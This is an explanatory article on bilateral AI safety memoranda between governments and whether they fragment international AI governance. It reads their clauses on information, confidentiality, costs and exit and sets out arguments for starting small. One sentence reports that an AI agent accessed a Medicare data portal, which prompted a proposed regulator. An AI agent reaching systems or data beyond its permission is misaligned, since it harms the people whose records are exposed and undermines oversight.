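# Bilateral AI safety memoranda and the fragmentation of international AI governance

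## Background: AI safety institutes, memoranda and what fragmentation means

A bilateral AI safety memorandum is a written agreement between two governments on how their public bodies for testing advanced AI will work together. The governments usually agree to share information about the most capable models and compare testing methods, and sometimes to do joint research. The United States and the United Kingdom signed the first in April 2024. Four more followed in 2026, among Australia, Canada, the UK and Norway, while a ten-member international network of similar bodies continued to operate.

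People disagree about whether so many small agreements help or hinder progress towards common international rules. They disagree partly because they use the word "fragmentation" loosely. It can mean only that many agreements exist, or that the agreements conflict.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute ("institute" below) is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain has an AI Security Institute, Canada an AI Safety Institute, France a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, and the United States a Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

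The institutes' core work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might give a model a series of increasingly difficult hacking tasks and record how far it gets, or try to persuade it to comply with a dangerous request. Mondaq, a legal news service, lists the British institute's other two functions as research and the exchange of information. The memoranda mostly serve the exchange of information.

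Test results are most useful before the public can use a model, when the developer can still fix what the testers find. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that, as of October 2026, major developers gave Britain's institute pre-release access under voluntary agreements. The institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' willingness to hand over their models.

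Governments began to build AI safety institutes around the time of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A few private companies made nearly all the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and did most of the testing, so governments had to rely on the companies selling the models to tell them whether a new one could, for example, help someone attack a power grid. At the summit, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised serious risks from frontier AI and called for cooperation in understanding them. The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". The American institute came out of the same summit and was to devise tests that businesses could run before launching a system, according to Capacity Media's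 *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

Other countries followed at different times. Australia signed the declaration of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and its industry minister, Tim Ayres, later described an institute as a commitment Australia had made there (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, transcript). The government did not announce one until 25 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2025). From the start, the institute's job included "fostering bilateral and multilateral engagement on AI safety" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

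Australia signed both of its 2026 memoranda before it had a working institute. On 25 May 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* described the body as "currently being established". It opened on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. The Shepparton News reported that in July the responsible assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, told an audience in Sydney that the institute had begun testing AI tools.

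Australia's institute is small. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, put its budget at A$29.4 million over four years. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) compares this with about A$50 million over five years for Canada's institute, about A$11 million a year for Singapore's and around A$460 million for Britain's in the 2025 spending review. Australia therefore spends roughly A$7 million a year, compared with A$10 million for Canada and far more for Britain. The institute's early projects are also modest. One, with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, examines what happens when AI agents interact without supervision. The other, with CSIRO, the national science agency, is about making systems act as their users intend.

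Australia has also begun to separate testing from enforcement. In November 2026 the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

### What a memorandum is, and why governments use one

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what governments intend to do together. It normally has no legal force, so a state that ignores one may disappoint its partner but does not usually break international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong for which the other side can seek a remedy.

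These documents are worded differently from treaties. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) closes with a clause stating that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law" and that cooperation is subject to each side's laws, policies and available resources. It calls the two governments "Participants", where a treaty would normally call them "Parties", and they commit mostly to "explore" things. A UK-Ukraine declaration on defence AI, which the UK government (2026) published in August, likewise records "shared political intent" and disclaims binding obligations.

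Governments seldom explain in public why they prefer this form, but the attractions are not hard to work out.

One advantage of a memorandum is speed. A British government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and a formal treaty in the United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A memorandum needs no ratification, and two ministers can sign one at a meeting, as Charlton and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Governments can also start work before they have settled the details. The UK–Ukraine declaration, for example, provides for pilot projects first and further arrangements within a few months.

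A memorandum is also easy to leave, because a government can let it lapse by doing nothing. A state can withdraw from a treaty only as the treaty or the general law allows, and if the treaty has no exit clause, the default is twelve months' notice, if withdrawal is possible at all. Officials have a decent reason to want the freedom a memorandum gives them, since the important AI risks may look different in two years. But a partner cannot rely on the promise outlasting a change of minister or a budget cut, and an outsider cannot infer from a signature that any work followed.

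Four agreements count as memoranda here because they record intentions, though only the Australia–Canada and Australia–UK agreements of 2026 have "memorandum" in their titles. The UK–Canada text is called a "partnership" and the UK–Norway text a "statement of intent". Institutes also sign memoranda with companies, and Australia's AI Safety Institute mentions such agreements with frontier AI labs, but these are separate from agreements between states.

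### The agreements in order

- April 2024: the US and the UK signed their agreement. It took effect immediately, and the two governments undertook to develop similar ones with other countries, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*.
- May 2024: Canada and the UK announced a partnership between their institutes. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence* presents it as part of a "growing network of Institutes".
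- November 2024: the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- February 2025: the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- March 2026: Australia and Canada announced a memorandum during a visit to Australia by the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes it as a framework for technical cooperation.
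- 25 May 2026: Australia and the UK signed theirs, which the British side announced in the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.
- 13 October 2026: the UK and Canada renewed and widened their 2024 partnership, as the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out.
- 12 November 2026: ministers from the UK and Norway signed their statement of intent in Oslo.

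The list could be longer. The AI Security Institute's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security* covers the same subject. The Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) pairs AI with national control of technology. The UK–Ukraine declaration also concerns AI, though for defence. The number of agreements depends on how narrowly one defines "AI safety", which is a reason to be wary of any argument that rests on the total.

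The 2025 name changes came with changes of emphasis, most clearly in the United States. Capacity Media reported that the renamed centre would evaluate both American and "adversary" AI systems, work on voluntary agreements with developers and study international competition. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the overhaul as freeing innovators from standards that had limited them. The centre still tests models, so it is still an institute in the sense used here. But British or Canadian officials who agree to work with it now have a partner with a more national brief than it had in April 2024.

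### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Australian government was already using the new name when it announced the memorandum with Canada in March 2026.

The membership has been steadier. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), written around the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members the Network had at its founding: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was still a member a year after it overhauled its own institute. China, which has some of the strongest developers outside the United States, is not a member, and neither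 is Norway.

Diplomats would call the Network plurilateral because it operates among a chosen group of states. A multilateral body, such as the United Nations, is open to all or nearly all states. Governments use these terms loosely, and the Australian account of the memorandum with Britain refers to the Network's "multilateral" work. The Network runs joint tests and publishes guidance for evaluators, but it does not license models or bind its members to rules.

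### Three kinds of fragmentation

Fragmentation is the division of a policy field among several agreements and bodies with different members, rules or methods. The most useful account of it comes from environmental politics. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (2009), Frank Biermann, Philipp Pattberg, Harro van Asselt and Fariborz Zelli argued that nearly every field of international policy is fragmented to some degree, so the interesting question is what kind of fragmentation a field has. They proposed judging this by how closely the institutions fit together, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the important actors support the same institutions or rival ones.

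They call fragmentation synergistic when one core institution includes almost all the countries that matter, and the other arrangements are closely tied to it and follow the same norms. Their example was ozone protection, where the Montreal Protocol, its later amendments and a framework convention form a single structure even though not every state ratified every part. The closest case in AI is the Australia–UK memorandum. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the two countries aim to support the Network's work as well as their own.

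In cooperative fragmentation, the institutions are loosely connected and some countries stay outside the main one, but the norms do not conflict and the outsiders keep working with the members. Biermann and his co-authors use the example of climate policy, where the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol but remained in the UN climate convention. The UK–Norway statement is an AI example because it links a member of the Network to a non-member through shared testing practice and an aim of "more complementary and interoperable" governance.

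Conflictive fragmentation occurs when institutions have little connection with each other, have incompatible norms and are supported by different major powers. The original example was plant genetic resources, over which the Convention on Biological Diversity and the trade rules on intellectual property conflict. None of the 2026 agreements fits this description, but a hypothetical AI case would be two groups of states, one requiring developers to submit models for testing abroad and the other prohibiting it.

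These labels need care when applied to AI. The Network has no authority comparable to that of the ozone treaties, and not all the actors that matter support it, since China is outside it. Even the Australia–UK memorandum is therefore synergistic only in a weak sense. The classification also relies on what governments wrote down, and two institutes could easily promise to support the Network and then develop tests whose results nobody can compare.

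Under this scheme, having many agreements does not by itself show that they conflict. If each of the Network's ten members signed a memorandum with every other member, there would be 45 memoranda, and all of them could be compatible. Even two agreements can conflict if one forbids what the other requires.

A serious dispute can also arise without a complicated set of agreements. According to news reports in September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The Indian Express reported in October that Narayan was confident of access and that his institute was by then evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The US and British governments both belonged to the Network and had signed the first of the bilateral agreements with each other.

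## What the memoranda commit governments to

Governments have published two of the five agreements in full, the Australia–Canada memorandum of March 2026 and the UK–Norway statement of November 2026. They released summaries of the US–UK and Australia–UK memoranda. For the UK–Canada partnership, only a joint announcement is public. The Australia–Canada memorandum is by far the most detailed. It deserves a clause-by-clause reading because it settles questions that a press release can skip, such as who pays, who may see what information, and how a party can withdraw.

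### The Australia–Canada memorandum

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) has fifteen clauses. The parties are two government departments rather than the institutes, which made practical sense because Australia's institute did not open until June.

Clause 2.1 lists what cooperation "may include". The departments may exchange information on AI technologies, risks and evaluations. They may coordinate work on interoperable standards for evaluating AI, meaning standards that are worded differently but similar enough for one country to use results obtained under the other's. They may study synthetic content (material that AI has generated or heavily altered) and do joint research on safeguards for advanced systems. They may work on measurement science, which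 here means finding reliable ways to test AI at every stage from development to use. Staff may move between the institutes, and between non-governmental organisations in the two countries. The departments may also add anything else they both agree on.

The list of activities in the Australia-Canada memorandum covers almost everything two testing bodies might want to do together, but it says only that the departments "may" do these things, so they could do none of them and still comply. The list also focuses less on frontier models than one might expect. It mentions synthetic content twice because the two countries had already worked on it together. It does not mention jointly testing a particular model, warning the other side when one institute finds a dangerous capability, or sharing pre-release access. The catch-all item would allow all three, but neither government has grounds to expect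 them.

Clause 3 contains the only deadlines. Each department is to name the officials in charge and tell the other in writing within 30 days of the memorandum taking effect, and the two are to write a joint workplan within 180 days. These are the firmest promises because someone with access to the files could check whether the departments kept them.

Outsiders cannot be sure when the workplan was due. The deadline was 180 days after the memorandum took effect, which happened on the date of the last signature, but the published version has no dates beside the signatures. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*, Charlton signed it at the AI summit in India, where the Norwegian government dates a ministerial meeting to 19 February. But the text lists two officials as the signatories, Helen Wilson for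 Australia and Samir Chhabra for Canada, with Chhabra signing on behalf of Alexandra Dostal, who heads the Canadian institute. If the 180 days began on 19 February, the workplan was due by 18 August 2026. If they began on 5 March, when the department published the text, it was due by 1 September. The departments did not promise to publish the workplan, so its absence from a government website would not show that they had missed the deadline.

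The limits on information matter more for safety work. Under clause 5.1, the departments may exchange information, but the memorandum "does not authorise the sharing of classified, sensitive or protected information" that carries a security classification. Suppose the Canadian institute discovers that a new model can break into the control systems of a power station, and Canadian officials classify the finding. The institute could not pass it to Australia under this memorandum, although it is the kind of finding a partner would most want.

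The finding might still reach Canberra another way. "Does not authorise" is weaker than "forbids", and clause 5.3 leaves room for separate arrangements on information. Both countries also belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, the UK and New Zealand.

The clause's phrase about security classification seems to qualify all three adjectives. If so, the clause does not restrict commercially sensitive material, such as test results a developer supplied in confidence, unless a government has classified it. Clause 5.2 is a separate obstacle to sharing such material, since it makes every exchange subject to domestic law and policy.

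Clause 6 deals with what happens to information once the other side has it. The departments "are expected to treat as confidential" whatever they receive, including things officials say in conversation. A department that intends to disclose the material will "seek to provide reasonable notice" and will tell the recipient that it is confidential. The government that supplied the material therefore gets a warning, at best, and no veto. The clause has five exceptions:

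- information the recipient already had
- public information
- information from a third party that imposed no extra confidentiality conditions
- information the recipient obtained or developed independently
- information the supplier has agreed in writing to release

Commercial non-disclosure agreements have much the same exceptions, but they are contracts, so a company that breaks one can be taken to court. If a government broke the memorandum, the other could only complain. A developer would probably want a contract before information about its unreleased model was shared. The departments seem to have foreseen this, since clause 4 leaves intellectual property to separate instruments and gives non-disclosure and licensing agreements as examples.

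Clause 7 excludes information about identifiable people from the arrangement. Under clause 8, each side coordinates with the other "as appropriate" before it releases general information about joint work, and both give credit. Neither has to publish anything, so the two institutes could find a serious flaw in a widely used model and keep quiet about it without departing from the memorandum.

Under clause 10, each department bears its own costs, and neither should expect the other to commit extra spending. The institutes must therefore cover any secondment or joint study from their existing resources, and an Australian institute with roughly A$7 million a year would notice the loss of two or three good engineers. Governments that want to fund each other's research do so separately. In 2025, Canada committed $1 million to the Alignment Project, a research programme of the British institute,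 according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 version of the UK–Canada partnership provides for such a payment.

The memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations (clause 12), so a court would have little to enforce. The departments are to resolve disputes by consultation and may not refer them to a court, a tribunal or any other third party (clause 11), which seems to exclude even a mediator. The memorandum has no end date. Either side can leave by giving at least six months' written notice, and the two then discuss what to do about unfinished work (clause 15).

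Because the memorandum has no legal force, its six-month notice period for withdrawal works more as a courtesy than an obligation. It gives the partner time to finish a study or bring a secondee home, provided the departing government honours it.

Canada appears to reuse these clauses. In July 2026 its institute signed a memorandum with South Korea's, and the areas of work listed in Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) closely follow the Australian list. Both include exchanges on "AI technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations", as well as work on synthetic content, measurement science and ways to reduce risk. The Korean version's passage on standards is more explicit about frontier AI. A government that signs nearly the same clauses with each partner is unlikely to make contradictory written commitments.

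### The Australia–UK memorandum

Australian ministers linked to the full text of the memorandum with Canada when they announced it. Neither Australia nor Britain appears to have published the text of the memorandum between them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published an overview, and its *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* offers "further information". The British government issued a press release.

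According to the overview from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the two countries aim to share information on emerging capabilities and risks and on good testing practice, to do joint research on how to measure and manage risks, and to support the Network. The text of the Canadian memorandum, by contrast, does not mention the Network, although Australian officials mentioned it when they announced the agreement.

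The UK government put more emphasis on security when describing the memorandum. It said the institutes will track how frontier models could help cyber attackers and how they could strengthen defences. It also expected the agreement to "open the door to staff exchanges", which do not appear in the Australian overview or press release. The memorandum may include a clause on staff that Australian officials did not think worth listing, or the British press office may have been expressing a hope.

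The summaries omit who pays, how long the agreement lasts, how either side can leave and how the two settle disputes. They also omit any terms on confidentiality or classified material, and whether the institutes must produce a workplan. They do not include the agreement's legal status either, but it is probably non-binding, since a government that wanted a binding agreement would be unlikely to call it a memorandum of understanding.

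The Canadian text may be an unreliable guide to the gaps. There is a little evidence that the drafting overlapped. The Australian press release describes cooperation on the "responsible development, deployment, governance and use of safe and trustworthy AI", a phrase that also appears in the opening paragraph of the Canadian memorandum. But governments often copy opening paragraphs, so the shared wording is weak evidence about the clauses on money or secrecy. Britain might have wanted different terms on secrecy in particular, because its institute tests unreleased models and has more to protect.

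### The US–UK memorandum and the 2025 technology deal

The US–UK memorandum of April 2024 is in one respect the most specific of the five. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) only summarises its "key elements". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary who signed for Britain, listed the same joint activities two weeks later in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

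The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, computing infrastructure and procedures. This goal is more ambitious than the interoperable standards in the Australia–Canada text, which let each side keep its own approach as long as the results are compatible. The institutes also intended to do technical research together, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

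Only one of the five agreements includes a commitment to run a specific test, and that commitment is modest. The test uses a publicly accessible model, so the institutes could run it without asking a developer for anything.

The two sides also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", in line with national laws, regulations "and contracts". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* says the governments will share "vital information" about models and does not mention contracts. But the contract condition could let a company that did not sign the memorandum limit how much the two governments learn from each other. If a developer lets the British institute test an unreleased model under a contract that restricts who may see the results, the institute can tell the Americans only what the contract allows.

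The two governments returned to the subject in the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, which also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK sets out the full terms. Under one item on a long list, the two institutes are to pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" by working on standards and metrology (the science of measurement), improving their understanding of the most advanced models and exchanging staff. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes this partnership as both strengthened and refocused. The change of focus is clear in the 2025 item, which omits the joint test included in the 2024 list and does not use the word "safety", although safety was the subject of that earlier list.

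The terms of the 2025 deal resemble the Australia–Canada ones. The deal is not binding and commits neither government to spend money. Either government can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date. These terms show what the two governments were willing to sign in 2025, but not what they wrote a year and a half earlier.

In practice the notice period gave Britain no protection. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported that the United States suspended implementation of the deal in mid-December 2025 after seeking trade concessions outside it. According to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025), American officials were frustrated with Britain's reluctance to tackle trade barriers such as its rules on food and industrial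 goods. On 17 December the British government wanted to resume talks quickly.

The Americans arguably did not need to give notice. The deal takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement, so Britain had agreed to make cooperation between two testing institutes depend, at least formally, on trade talks. The deal also leaves existing agreements between the two countries unaffected, so by that wording the 2024 memorandum should have survived the suspension.

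### The UK–Canada partnership

The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 began with fairly concrete promises. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two countries agreed to make arrangements for secondments and to share computing resources. The British institute was to share its priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national computing facility, with the Canadian institute for their joint research. The governments also said they would work towards a memorandum of understanding.

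The renewal does not mention that memorandum. The Cabinet Office published the renewal as a news story, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) has the same wording under the heading "Statement". The renewal covers standards, information and technical work.

The governments will collaborate on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". They will also look for areas where common international standards might be possible later. The word "recognition" makes this the closest any of the five agreements comes to mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's test results or certificates without repeating the work. But the governments referred to recognising practices, and a government can approve of another country's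 testing methods without relying on the results.

In June 2026 the national standards bodies of Britain, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Singapore signed a separate memorandum, according to *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026). They plan to agree on concepts, requirements and test methods before formal standard-setting begins, and to submit joint drafts to the AI committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Their pilot projects will be in fields such as manufacturing and health care, so the overlap with frontier testing may be small. Even so, three of the governments with bilateral AI agreements now have a second route to common standards that does not go through their institutes.

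Britain and Canada will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", which already have rules for classified material. Seven months earlier, Australia and Canada had kept such material out of their agreement. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so members such as Japan, France and South Korea would need some other way to learn of a finding shared through those channels.

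The technical part is vaguer. The institutes will establish regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, but they will only be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The wording on staff is weaker than in 2024, and the offer of shared computing is gone. However, the governments describe the renewal as building on the earlier partnership and may regard the old promises as still in force.

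"Coordinated evaluations" could mean that both institutes run the same tests on the same model, divide the tests between them, or merely tell each other their plans. Running the same tests would be valuable because it would show whether the institutes get the same results, while sharing plans would mostly help them avoid duplicating work.

### The UK–Norway statement

Britain and Norway signed the broadest and least definite of the five agreements. In the text published by the Cabinet Office, ministers "committed to explore" six areas, including AI testing.

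The first area is computing, where the two countries will consider commercial hosting for national computing resources and public-sector work, and trials of semiconductors and other AI hardware from either country. The second is defence, where Britain's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI are to look for military systems they could develop, test and adopt together. The third is testing, followed by international governance, research policy and the overlap between AI and fields such as quantum technology and biotechnology.

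On testing, the British institute and AI Norway would share good practice and exchange knowledge about advanced systems, involving the two countries' cybersecurity agencies where relevant. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) describes AI Norway as a hub within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency that promotes responsible development and use of AI. That role is broader than testing frontier models, and the British institute would probably provide most of the technical knowledge for some time.

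The statement disclaims legal force and has no deadlines, confidentiality rules or exit clause. A government hardly needs a withdrawal procedure here, since the statement expresses only an intention to explore cooperation. According to Xinhua, Norway's government expects a later memorandum to specify the cooperation, and such terms would fit more naturally there.

Norway had used the same form before. In their statement after the ministers' meeting in February 2026, Norway and Canada also "committed to explore collaboration in the following potential areas", with access to computing listed first. That statement has no clause on funding, withdrawal or legal status.

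### The terms side by side

In the table, "not published" means that the governments have released only a summary or an announcement, which does not cover the point. "No term" means that the full text is public and does not cover the point.

| | Australia–Canada (March 2026) | Australia–UK (May 2026) | US–UK (April 2024) | UK–Canada (October 2026) | UK–Norway (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
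| **Information** | May exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations | Share information on capabilities, risks and good testing practice | Share information across all activities, within laws and contracts | Regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods | Explore sharing testing practice and knowledge of advanced systems |
| **Joint research** | May research measurement, safeguards and synthetic content | Research on measuring, testing and managing risks | Technical research; at least one joint test of a public model | Explore coordinated evaluations | No term on safety research; explore joint defence development |
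| **Staff exchange** | May exchange staff, including between non-governmental bodies | Possible, according to the British press release only | Explore | Explore | No term |
| **Standards** | May coordinate work on interoperable standards for evaluation | Good practice in testing; nothing published on formal standards | Shared approach to evaluations; international standards with other governments | Interoperable standards; identify areas for common ones | Explore cooperation on international standards |
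| **Sensitive material** | No authority to share classified material; confidentiality clause | Not published | Not published, apart from the limits in laws and contracts | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting | No term |
| **Money** | None; each side bears its own costs | Not published | Not published | Not published | Subject to available resources |
| **Legal status** | Not binding | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not binding |
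| **Exit** | Six months' written notice | Not published | Not published | Not published | No term |
| **Multilateral work** | Internationally recognised standards; Network not named | Support for the Network | Similar partnerships with other countries; international standards | Common international standards; Network not named | Cooperation in multilateral bodies; Network not named |

In the row on multilateral work, two of the Network's absences are unsurprising, because the US–UK memorandum predates the Network and Norway is not a member. The UK–Canada omission is more surprising, because in 2024 the two governments committed to developing an international network of institutes. Their 2026 announcement mentions the Five Eyes, the G20 and the UN General Assembly, but not the Network. This may be a drafting accident, and both countries remained members.

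Most governments would fill the gaps in the rows on money, legal status and exit with roughly what Australia and Canada wrote, so those gaps are less worrying than they look. It is harder to guess how governments would fill the gap on sensitive material, because the public texts differ on it.

### Access to models and acceptance of test results

Companies are not parties to these agreements, and none of the published texts obliges a company to give anyone access to a model. Institutes get access through law or separate arrangements with developers, such as the one in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026).

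On the public evidence, the governments have not committed an institute that obtains pre-release access to include its partner, to ask the developer whether it may do so, or even to tell the partner that a test is under way.

None of the governments has agreed in a published text to accept another's test results. Doing so properly would require rules on which tests count, how each side checks that the other's testers are competent, and how long a result stays valid when a developer keeps changing its model. The five agreements contain no such rules. Mutual recognition would also achieve less here than in ordinary trade, where it lets a manufacturer sell a product abroad without a second round of tests. The British institute does not license models, so Canada could not treat its results as a licence. Accepting them would save Canadian testers some work but would not, by itself, clear a model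 for use in Canada.

The full texts of the 2025 technology deal, the 2024 UK–Canada partnership and the Canada–Norway statement contain no promise to accept results and no duty on companies to provide access. The unpublished parts of the US–UK and Australia–UK memoranda might contain a promise to accept results, but that seems unlikely. It would be the first among these agreements, and ministers who were keen to advertise possible staff exchanges would have had good reason to announce it.

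If the British institute tested a new model and the Canadian institute wanted to rely on the result, the Canadians would have to ask for it. The British would have to check their contract with the developer before replying, and the Canadians could still rerun the tests.

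## The case for two-country agreements as first steps towards shared rules

Defenders of the memoranda can admit that the texts promise little, because their case rests on what the agreements may lead to. Two governments that start by comparing test methods develop habits and wording that others can adopt, and these may develop into shared rules. The alternative is to wait for a treaty that both the United States and China would have to accept, which looked remote in late 2026. The signing governments make parts of this case, as do outside advocates of cooperation among middle powers, states such as the UK, Canada and Australia that have diplomatic and technical weight but do not lead frontier AI development.

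### Who makes the case

At Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney called for coalitions built issue by issue, with "partners who share enough common ground to act together". He was talking about foreign policy as a whole, but the idea suits AI, where Canada can work with Australia on testing and with Norway on computing without first agreeing on everything else.

William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, quoted that line with approval in *The Future of Multilateralism* (2026), a speech he gave in Oxford on 30 April. He wanted middle powers to create "plurilateral networks of cooperation" while reforming the older international bodies, and he thought well-drafted agreements among a few key countries could achieve a great deal.

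Two days before Hague's speech, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, made the British government's case in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026). She said Britain should work more closely with other middle powers, "including on setting the standards for how AI is deployed", and listed existing partnerships with Germany, France, Canada and Japan as a base. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, signed the Australian memorandum the following month.

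Kendall's reasons were partly about Britain's own interests. She wanted the country to be an "indispensable partner" because that would give it leverage, and she presented the AI Security Institute as one of its strengths. She also denied that this would weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (July 2026) argues that a strategy resting on closeness to the United States alone "looks less sensible with every passing day", after disputes over Britain's digital services tax and its online regulation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* says that middle powers that build no framework of their own fall back on one convened by Washington. Its example is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. The European Union joined in June 2026, although France had at first opposed the move.

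### Five arguments for starting small

Two governments can usually agree faster than twenty. Carney proposed a global board on AI safety in mid-September 2026, and on 3 December his AI minister still could not confirm that it would be set up. In the meantime, Britain renewed its partnership with Canada and signed a statement with Norway.

But the number of signatories may matter less than how much they promise. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders endorsed the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. The call was not binding, so signing was easy. Two-country agreements have a clearer advantage when governments want working arrangements as well as a statement. Australia and Canada set themselves deadlines for naming officials and writing a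 workplan. Twenty-two governments would have struggled to do the same, particularly if some had no testing body from which to name officials.

The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to start small. An account of how testers got a model to break into a power station's controls would also help an attacker, and every extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. As an example of this kind of work, Kendall said that the British institute had tested and confirmed Anthropic's April 2026 claim that its Mythos model could discover new cyber vulnerabilities. A government might well share the details of such a test with one close ally but refuse to share them with nine other members of the Network.

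This is probably the best of the five arguments, but it supports the memoranda less than it seems to. Australia and Canada left classified material out of theirs, and Britain and Canada will rely on Five Eyes channels that are decades older than either institute. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the older intelligence partnership. A memorandum adds a named person at the other institute who can understand the finding when it arrives, which is useful, but much less so than a new channel would be.

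A new institute can also learn from an established one. Testers of a frontier model need secure computers, people who understand hacking or virology, and enough experience to notice when a model has failed only because they prompted it badly. Britain has been building up these resources since 2023, while Australia has barely started. According to Kendall, many countries want to work with Britain on these problems. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, offered the British institute's expertise at a remote meeting of leaders on 9 November.

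Training partners directly takes staff time, though, and Britain could not lend an engineer to each of thirty capitals as it could to Canberra. After the first few partners, published guidance or a course organised through the Network would reach more people for the same effort. Partners trained by Britain also tend to adopt its methods, which helps if the aim is common testing and gives Britain a large say in what the common tests look like. Kendall was open about wanting that kind of influence.

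The argument from common wording depends on governments reusing the same text across agreements. Canada's agreement with South Korea reuses much of the list of activities from Canada's agreement with Australia. If South Korea used the same list with Japan, and Japan with France, governments negotiating a wider agreement would already have accepted most of the text.

Tax law offers a good precedent for building shared rules from bilateral agreements. Governments have signed more than 3,000 bilateral tax treaties, most of which draw on model texts from the OECD or the United Nations. Because the treaties had such similar clauses, governments could amend large numbers of them at once through a single convention, which they began signing in 2017.

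But in tax the international model came first, and countries copied it into their bilateral treaties. AI has no equivalent model, and the Canadian clauses may be alike simply because Canadian officials reused their own draft. Countries that agree to the same wording may also apply it differently.

Finally, supporters say the small agreements bring work back to the Network. The published texts give this only modest support, since only the Australia–UK terms mention it. The overlap in membership is better evidence, since the same officials and institutes take part in both the agreements and the Network. Kendall said in April that Britain chaired the Network and would publish good practice in evaluating models at its next meeting, in July. The British institute published an account of good practice around the time of the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul. If British testers learn something useful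 while working with Canadians, they can share it through the Network.

Norway's position also supports the argument. Norway is outside the Network, but on 9 November it signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which recognises the Network's role in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare. Three days later it signed its statement with Britain. Because Norway has endorsed the Network's work and arranged to learn from its chair, it looks more like a future member than a rival, although it has not said that it wants to join.

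### The theory behind the view

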